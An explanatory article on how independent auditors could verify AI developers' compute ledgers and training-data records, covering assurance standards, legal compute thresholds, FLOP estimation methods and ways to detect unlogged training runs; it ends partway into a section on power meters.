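# Auditing AI developers' compute and training-data records, and how audit opinions report error rates

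## What is audited and what an audit opinion says

An independent auditor checks two sets of records that an AI developer keeps about its own work. The compute ledger lists every job that ran on the company's AI chips, with the team that ran it, how long it took and what it was for. The data provenance record lists the material used to train the company's models and shows where each part came from, when and under what terms the company got it, and how staff filtered it. The auditor compares these records with other evidence and publishes an opinion on whether outsiders can rely on them.

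Compute here means the amount of calculation chips do. Engineers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) or in chip-hours. Because chips differ in speed, a ledger can report its totals in H100-hours, the equivalent number of hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

Some legal duties now depend on these figures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer just above either threshold would have fewer duties if it were below it. Outsiders can only estimate which side a developer is on unless someone independent examines its records.

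### What the records look like

The entries below are invented, but they hold the kind of detail that an auditor would need. First, a line from a compute ledger:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | 0814-0317 |
| Owner | Post-training team |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H100 |
| Start and end | 14 August 2026, 06:00, to 17 August 2026, 06:00 |
| H100-hours | 147,456 |
| Purpose | Training: practice on coding tasks |

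And one from a data provenance record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Home-repair forum, public posts |
| Source | The company's own web crawler |
| Collected | 3 to 9 March 2026 |
| Terms | Site's terms of use as of 3 March, copy on file |
| Size | 41 gigabytes of text before filtering, 28 after |
| Filters | Duplicates, email addresses and phone numbers removed |

An auditor can check some of this by arithmetic. Running 2,048 chips for 72 hours makes 147,456 chip-hours, and if the scheduler (the software that assigns chips to jobs) shows that the job ended a day early, the entry is wrong. The purpose line is harder to check. A job in which one model writes text for another to learn from might count as training or as ordinary use of the first model, and the company needs a rule for classifying such jobs before anyone can call the entry right or wrong. Missing entries are the worst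 case, because an auditor who tests a thousand entries and finds them all correct still learns very little about jobs that nobody recorded.

### Statement, criteria, evidence, users

Accountants call a check of this sort an assurance engagement. It usually begins with a statement by the developer, for example: "From 1 July to 30 September 2026 we used 90 million H100-hours, 27 million of them to train new models." The developer takes responsibility for the figures by making the statement, and the auditor's job is to test them. (Assurance standards also allow a direct engagement, in which the auditor does the measuring.)

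The criteria are the written rules that determine whether the statement is right. Suppose that 9 million of those 27 million training hours went on runs that crashed and had to start again. The training figure is 27 million if the criteria count failed runs and 18 million if they don't. Without criteria, an honest company could report either figure. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for this work, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the people who read the opinion.

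The auditor then gathers evidence from scheduler logs, invoices for chips and electricity, and interviews with the engineers who launched the jobs. The auditor, rather than the developer, decides what to look at. The users of the opinion might be a regulator, an investor or a rival company that has agreed to the same limit on training. They depend on the auditor because they can't see the ledger themselves, and much of it is a trade secret.

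A misstatement is any difference between what the developer reports and what the criteria require, including omissions. An unintentional misstatement is an error, and an intentionally deceptive one is fraud. An auditor may suspect fraud, but only a court decides whether it occurred. Every record of this size contains small errors, so the auditor asks whether the misstatements are large enough to change a user's decision, a threshold called materiality.

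Audit opinions give one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor says that, in their opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, which is lower, the auditor does less work, much of it questioning staff and comparing figures, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. The difference matters because an auditor who looked in few places can truthfully report this.

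Four opinions are possible:

- A clean opinion states that the record is right in every respect large enough to matter.
- A qualified opinion states that the record is sound except for a particular matter, which the auditor describes.
- An adverse opinion states that the record as a whole is materially wrong.
- A disclaimer of opinion states that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form a view.

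None of these includes an error rate. A regulator who reads a clean opinion on the 90 million H100-hours learns that the auditor expects any errors to fall below the materiality threshold, but not whether they come to a tenth of it or nine tenths. Anyone who wants an error rate needs the auditor to estimate it and publish it alongside the opinion.

### Which standards apply

ISAE 3000 (Revised) comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors use in much of the world. It can cover a compute ledger because it is a general standard that prescribes no particular subject. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that it remains in use for assurance on anything other than historical financial information and sustainability information.

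Sustainability information is moving to a new standard, ISSA 5000, which takes over for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). An AI developer's ledger of chip-hours would still fall under ISAE 3000. If the developer multiplied those chip-hours by the chips' power draw and published the electricity use in a sustainability report, that figure would fall under ISSA 5000.

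The nearest equivalent in the United States is AT-C section 205, part of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' attestation standards. It covers examinations, or reasonable-assurance engagements where an accountant tests a company's assertion. AT-C section 210 covers the limited-assurance version, called a review.

All of these are general rules for doing the work, and the criteria have to come from somewhere else. ISAE 3000, for example, doesn't settle whether crashed runs count. More specific guidance may come. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024 2027* (2026), updated in March, adds a project on "Other Subject Matter-Specific Assurance Engagements". The IAASB is gathering information for the project and hasn't decided on the next step. The project's title is broad enough to include AI records but doesn't mention them.

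A smaller change, to the rules on using outside experts, may matter sooner. Few accountants can read a training log, so an accounting firm that examined a compute ledger would have to bring in engineers. The international ethics code for accountants has new provisions on using such experts, and the IAASB's *Basis For Conclusions Experts Narrow Scope Amendments* (2026) describes a project to keep the board's own standards consistent with them. The Accountant, a trade publication, lists ISAE 3000 (Revised) among the four standards the project covers.

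### Model evaluation and financial audit

Most of what the press calls AI auditing is model evaluation. Evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. An audit of records tests a claim about the past, such as how many hours of compute the company used or where a dataset came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper led from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), makes much the same distinction. It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a training-compute figure, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of models and of the organisations that run them. A full audit, as the paper defines it, includes both.

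Model evaluations and audits of training records have different weaknesses. Evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them, and they are also short of time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with an OpenAI model before its release, although under the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Auditors don't need access before a launch to check the logs of a training run, and can return to them for as long as the company keeps them. But the logs come from the company's own software and staff, who may have known that an auditor would read them. Even an accurate ledger is no evidence that a model is safe, because it only shows what the chips did.

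An audit of financial statements is closer in method, since ISAE 3000 and the financial auditing standards share most of their concepts, but it is about money. A company can record every dollar it paid for cloud computing correctly, under the right heading, and still list a large training run under customer service in its compute ledger. The ledger would then be materially wrong even though the accounts were clean. Invoices and payments are still useful to the ledger's auditors because other auditors have already reviewed them.

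### Who is asking for audits

Calls for outside auditors multiplied in September 2026. Most concern safety controls, and compute and data records are only a minor topic.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the call that bears most directly on a compute ledger. On 12 September he urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Whether a company has slowed down depends partly on where its chip-hours went, which a proposed regular report, the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), is meant to show. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. He also quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo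 thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because auditors need access to people above all. That seems too strong for a compute ledger, which an auditor can sample and recompute, but it is fair for the ledger's purpose column, because the person who launched a job may be the only one who can explain it.

California has gone furthest in building a profession of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law creates a category of state-designated auditor, the independent verification organisation, for firms that can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency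 until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. Nine days after signing, Newsom moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order also sets 1 December 2027 as the date for the public register of AI auditors required by a companion law, AB 1405.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, but an audit can give them some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The statute mentions neither compute nor training data. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A ledger could plausibly fit that definition, since a developer has to count its compute to know whether SB 53 applies to it,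 but this is unsettled. The law also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing professional assurance standards as far as practicable, so the criteria could draw on ISAE 3000 and AT-C 205.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Each audit report must state its scope, results and limitations, any remedies for deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must also include a signed statement of compliance. The listed requirements do not include an assurance level or an error rate.

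Requirements on the developers themselves may follow. On 18 November, the Governor of California published recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and for a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A state probably couldn't enforce such a cap without trustworthy records of how much compute goes into AI-run research. Illinois's SB 315 already requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, though the law centres on how companies manage catastrophic risk.

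At the federal level, the only text is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers a company should have: internal controls over its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The accord sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Because the signatories have yet to agree on the criteria for an assurance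 engagement, two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues are the fullest proposal for what an AI auditor should be able to conclude. At higher levels, the auditor has more time and access and takes fewer of the company's claims on trust. The table covers only what matters for compute and data records, and the costs are the paper's rough estimates.

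| Level | Time and cost | Evidence on compute and data | What the auditor can conclude | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's attestations about its training processes | No glaring problem in the one system examined | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Compute allocation records; samples of training logs; parts of the training data | Practice matched policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
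| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin; training data | No undisclosed run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

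Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged the best existing practice to be at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They acknowledge that compute accounting is technically hard, and that at the lower levels an auditor will probably have to take a company's claims about its compute on trust.

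The AALs are easy to confuse with the accountants' two levels because AAL-1 is labeled "limited assurance". But the AALs mostly measure how well an auditor understands the risks of a whole company, whereas reasonable and limited assurance are levels of confidence in one particular statement. An accounting firm could in principle give reasonable assurance on the 90 million H100-hours without having a view on whether the company is safe.

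An omitted training run is a misstatement, so a firm that gives reasonable assurance on the total implies that it would probably have noticed a large one. Brundage and colleagues do not expect an auditor below AAL-3 to catch undisclosed runs. An auditor with the access typical of AAL-2 could therefore vouch for the entries in a ledger, but would need an independent measure of how much computing the company could have done to vouch for the total. If the ledger fell short of that measure, Brundage and colleagues note that the company may be trying to mislead its auditors, or may not know everything its staff are running.

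## How a training-compute figure is calculated

Developers calculate the amount of arithmetic in a training run rather than counting it step by step. They use either the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover the thresholds in the AI Act. Each method involves one multiplication, and most of the disagreement is about which computation to include.

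### From the model

For a typical language model, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, takes about four.

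Take a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, close enough for small choices to matter.

An auditor can, with some care, get P from the model's configuration file and D from the training logs. The European Commission offers the formula only for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token needs the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP as the example. A developer who entered the full trillion would report ten times that figure.

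D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's annex was trained on 61 billion tokens of text 164 times over, so the Commission enters about 10 trillion. The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another. This computation grows with the length of the text a model reads at once and can be substantial when a developer trains on very long documents.

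### From the chips

The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, and H is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips reach. They never reach all of it, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for an H100. At 40% utilisation, one H100-hour comes to about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP, so the example run takes about 6.3 million H100-hours, or 26 days on 10,000 chips.

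The compute ledger should give an auditor N and L. Utilisation is harder to determine, and it has a large effect on the result. The same 6.3 million H100-hours come to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation and just over 10^25 at 45%. Peak speed depends on precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumes the wrong precision can be out by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision.

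The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, includes a rougher version of this method in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. This version multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. For the example, that gives 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the figure from the model. The result still works as an upper limit, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. If the upper limit is below a threshold, the actual compute is too, whatever the utilisation.

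*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify a declared figure, but the auditor has to ask where the utilisation figure came from. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the 6 × P × D figure for a stretch of training by the number of operations the chips could have done in that time at peak speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula gives 6 × P × D again, so the agreement is not evidence that the declared figure is correct. The auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as readings from the chips or a short test run that the auditor watches.

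Comparing the two formulas gives an odd result for one of the Commission's own examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters. The Commission attributes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to this model, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. To reach that total by the formula that uses parameters and tokens, the model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. An auditor would want to know whether the true utilisation was far below 50%, or whether some of the hours went on other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from.

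### When chips repeat the forward pass

During training, the chips have to keep the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass needs them. In a large model these take up a great deal of memory, so engineers often throw them away and have the chips run the forward pass again. A full repeat adds two operations per parameter per token, which makes eight in all:

8 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

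Counting these repeats puts the example run over the EU threshold, although the finished model is the same. Under the Commission's rules, the figure stays at 9 × 10^24 because developers may leave the repeats out. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving them out, on the grounds that the extra operations save memory and don't make the model more capable.

The hardware formula can hide which rule a developer used. If the chips in the example spent part of their 6.3 million hours repeating forward passes, they ran at about 53% of their peak, but the operations that the Commission counts used only 40% of it. Engineers call both figures utilisation. A developer who enters 53% instead of 40% gets 1.2 × 10^25 operations from the same ledger.

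### Thresholds in law

The EU counts training compute differently for each of its two thresholds, so a developer can have two correct figures for the same model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Only operations that directly update the parameters count towards this figure. The cumulative total for the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP also includes compute for other work that made the model more capable, such as generating training data.

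Neither threshold alone decides how a model is classified. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's SB 53, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Under SB 53 as enacted in 2025, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. This leaves open whether repeated forward passes and the compute used to generate training data count. The example run is at 9% of the US threshold, too small for these inclusions to affect whether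 it reaches that threshold.

### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues recommended a similar rule, which they call "inclusionary-by-default" counting. The Forum's May 2024 brief is narrower. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest rule, which would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project.

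| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes repeated to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Abandoned versions and experiments | Leave out if only the lessons survive | Leave out abandoned versions | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including rejects | Count | Not covered | Count |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | Leave out | Not covered | Count |
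| Tests of the model | Leave out | Not covered | Count, unless they serve only to reduce risks to society |
| Another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Count | Not covered | Leave out |

**Failed runs.** None of the three deals directly with a run that crashes and restarts. Suppose crashes in the example wiped out training on a trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which engineers then had to redo. It seems right to exclude the lost work under the Commission's general rule, since none of it survives in the finished model, while Casper and colleagues would presumably count it. If the criteria don't settle the question, the answer depends on which formula is used. The hardware formula includes the lost hours, because they are in the ledger, unless someone subtracts them. The formula based on the model excludes the lost work, provided that D counts only the tokens that contributed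 to the finished model.

Before a large run, staff test ideas in smaller experiments. The Commission excludes the compute used for these experiments if they improve the final model only through what people learnt from them. If the developer carries trained parameters from an experiment into the final model, the compute used to train those parameters counts. The auditor therefore has to trace where the final model's parameters came from, because a job with "experiment" in its purpose column may belong in the total.

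**Synthetic data** is training text that another model generated. Generating it takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generated 10 trillion tokens, and staff kept one trillion of them as part of the example's 15 trillion. The Commission counts the discarded tokens too, so generation adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, over the threshold. If the developer counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24. If the synthetic text is publicly accessible, the Commission lets the developer leave out the compute used to generate it.

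In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that scored well. Under the Commission's general rule, both generating the attempts and training on them should count. If the example model generated 2 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, generation would add 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training 1.2 × 10^24, bringing the model's total to 1.06 × 10^25. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a scoring model. It doesn't mention the compute used to run one, which should count under the general rule. Chips usually reach lower utilisation when generating text than when training, so an auditor who uses the hardware formula should apply it to each stage separately.

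The total includes fine-tuning, which is a developer's later training of its own model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of material. The Commission treats everything the developer does to the model after pre-training (the long first stage, on broad data) as development of the same model, even after release. Each update therefore adds to the total, and a model can cross the threshold months after its launch.

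A company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, that threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model classed as a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The example model isn't classed as a systemic risk, so its threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, some ninety times lower. Whether the company has any duties may therefore depend on whether the original developer published a compute figure.

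### The objection to narrow rules

Casper and colleagues set out seven principles for counting, which cover money as well as compute:

1. Count everything the developer spends on the project.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
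6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which can trigger duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

They object that the Forum's exclusions would let a developer move much of a project's work into exempt categories. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. By their account, V3 gained much of its ability by learning to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure leaves out the cost of training R1. The Commission's rules, which came out later that year, have the same gap, because they count the compute a larger model uses to write private text for a smaller one, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

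The objection is convincing for imitation, and for versions that a developer trains only to pick the best one, because that compute clearly improved the product. It is much less convincing for repeated forward passes, since two developers could train identical models and report figures a third apart because one had chips with less memory. Counting a whole project's compute is also difficult for an auditor, because one piece of research may feed into several models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is inevitable.

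Their fifth principle would help under any of these rules. If a developer listed 9 × 10^24 FLOP for updating parameters, 3 × 10^24 for repeated forward passes and 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data, an auditor could test each line separately, and each regulator could add up the lines its rules count.

### How exact the figure has to be

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true amount can be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. For any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true figure could exceed the threshold without falling outside the margin. The repeated forward passes have a larger effect than this margin, raising the figure in the example by a third.

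The margin is this wide partly because the Commission wants an estimate before the main training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the amount to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the compute it actually uses and notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold. The 30% margin applies to the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

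The Frontier Model Forum has a different 5% allowance, which lets developers leave out minor parts of the calculation as long as the omissions together change the total by less than 5%. In the example, the omissions could add at most about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, too little to bring the total up to the EU threshold.

"Best judgement" is hard to audit because it concerns what the developer believed. The developer's documentation is easier to test. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties, and an auditor can check whether the chip utilisation stated there matches what the chips later achieved. An error well within the 30% margin can still be material to a regulator if it hides the fact that a model crossed a compute threshold.

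### Anthropic's figure for its 2026 models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An auditor could test his claim about training compute.

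The claim has consequences for the American laws. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has pointed to the opposite problem. The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing, so regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold.

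Outsiders had to guess most of the numbers in the formulas. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov revises his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. He now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic and about half as many chips as he had assumed. He also notes that, given the word "most", Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold.

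An auditor would first check what "most" means, which depends on what counts as a separate model, since a developer can release several versions that share one pre-training run. The Forum proposes that developers report only the best version of each base model in a given period, such as six months. Counting every release could give a different majority. The auditor would also need to know whether the figure includes synthetic data and the training of any larger models that Claude learned from.

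After that, much of the work could be quick. At an H100's peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers and 14 million with 8-bit ones. If the ledger is complete, any model whose jobs total less than 14 million H100-hours is under the threshold, whatever its utilisation. The auditor would have to check that completeness against the company's chips and power use. Only models above that level would need the full calculation. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a model reaches 10^26 FLOP at about 70 million H100-hours. The auditor could then confirm or reject Kaplan's claim without publishing the compute figure for any single model.

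## Checking a compute ledger against chips, power and payments

A developer that gives an auditor its compute ledger is making five claims: the jobs took place, none is missing, their hours are right, those hours are recorded in the right period, and each job is labeled with the right purpose. Financial auditors test the same claims about a company's sales and purchases, and call them occurrence, completeness, accuracy, cut-off and classification. An auditor can test four of them by choosing entries from the ledger and looking for evidence of each job, but can't test completeness this way because a missing job has no entry.

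### Testing an entry

Take job 0814-0317 again, in which 2,048 H100s trained a model on coding tasks for 72 hours in August 2026.

| Claim | What could be wrong | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The job took place | The entry is a duplicate | Match it to the scheduler's record and to files the job left behind, such as saved copies of the model |
| The hours are right | 64 of the chips were out for repair for a day, so the entry is 1,536 hours too high | Recompute the hours from the chips that actually ran |
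| The period is right | Part of the job ran in another quarter | Compare the start and end times with the reporting dates |
| The purpose is right | The job wrote practice material for another model | Read the code, ask the engineer who launched the job, and trace where its output went |
| Nothing is missing | Another team used 2,048 chips that week and logged nothing | Start from a list that doesn't come from the ledger |

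Software can recompute the hours for every entry. Checking that those hours are recorded in the right quarter (cut-off) is nearly as mechanical. If the job had started at 06:00 on 29 September, 86,016 of its hours would have fallen in the third quarter and 61,440 in the fourth. A developer that records all of a job's hours in the quarter when the job ends would get the quarterly figures wrong, although its total for several years would hardly change.

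A job's purpose is harder to check because later events can change the right answer. Suppose engineers ran the coding job as an experiment and in October decided to build the next product on the model it produced. Under the European Commission's rules, the experiment's compute would then count towards the product, so an entry that was right in September may no longer be. The criteria have to state whether the developer must correct it.

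### Jobs that nobody logged

To find missing entries, an auditor has to start with evidence of computing and check it against the ledger. For example, the auditor can pick a random chip from the company's inventory and a random hour, then look for the ledger entry that covers them. If the chip was busy during that hour and no entry exists, the ledger is incomplete.

That test can't find chips that are missing from the inventory. Suppliers' delivery records may reveal those, and bank payments may reveal chips that the company rented. Neither will reveal work that a partner did for free on its own chips. Every outside list has gaps like this, so an auditor needs several, preferably from organisations that have no reason to leave out the same things.

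Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, makes a similar division in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Lifland writes that auditors must check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that no compute is hidden from them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on agreements between states, divides hidden compute into undeclared use of data centres that inspectors know about and data centres they don't know about. A ledger and meters can help with known data centres, but finding an unknown one takes supply-chain records, intelligence work or an employee who discloses it.

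Interviewing employees may cost less than using the other sources. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might know about an undeclared run. They propose interviews in which staff check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. But they warn that a company could divide up its work so that the only people who knew about such a run were loyal enough to lie.

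### Accounting for 100 million hours

Suppose that a developer's fleet has the computing power of about 45,300 H100s. The third quarter has 2,208 hours, so the fleet could supply 100 million H100-hours. The developer's records look like this:

| | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity of the fleet | 100 |
| Jobs in the ledger | 91 |
| Idle chips | 6 |
| Unexplained | 3 |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this approach compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, verifiers check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues use the term similarly but put more emphasis on sensors. The declared work has to add up to a total that the verifier estimates from measurements such as power use.

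At 40% utilisation, the 3 million unexplained hours are enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need about 7 million hours, so the unexplained hours seem too few for one within the quarter, provided someone has checked that the idle chips were idle. Without that check, the developer has 9 million unverified hours. A run could also be spread over several quarters, and three quarters with gaps this size would provide 9 million hours. The developer could also add unrecorded training to a declared model. A further 4 × 10^24 FLOP would take a model declared at 9 × 10^24 over the threshold.

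The gap may have an ordinary explanation. The inventory may have counted 2,700 new chips from 1 July although engineers did not switch them on until mid-August, or the logging software may have failed across the entire fleet for 66 hours. Either would account for the gap. An auditor can test both explanations by mapping the gap by chip and by hour. Thousands of short gaps across the fleet look like poor record-keeping, whereas a month-long gap on 4,096 neighbouring chips, which also comes to 3 million hours, looks much more like an unrecorded job. This pattern is weaker evidence than it used to be, because distributed training techniques let chips in separate places work on one model.

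Because the unexplained figure is a difference between large numbers, small errors in those numbers can change it substantially. A 1% error in the fleet's capacity is a million hours, or a third of the gap. Errors can also partly cancel out. If the ledger omitted 5 million hours of work and counted 2 million others twice, the gap would still be 3 million. Even a gap of zero would not prove that the ledger was complete, so an auditor has to test the entries as well as the total.

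### Counting the chips

The capacity figure can be no more accurate than the inventory it is based on. Financial auditors ask a company's bank for its account balance, and a compute auditor can similarly ask chip makers, leasing companies and cloud providers what they delivered and when. The auditor can then visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the inventory.

Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none left. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a hidden data centre may be hard to spot. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified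 now or in the near future.

The amount of compute is the easier of the two to check. The number of chips sets an upper limit on the work the fleet could have done. An auditor who multiplied that number by the hours in the quarter would get 100 million chip-hours, whether the chips trained a model or sat idle.

### Reading the power meters

Busy chips draw far more power than idle ones, so electricity readings can test the ledger's line for idle chips. Whether the test is precise enough depends on where the meters are.

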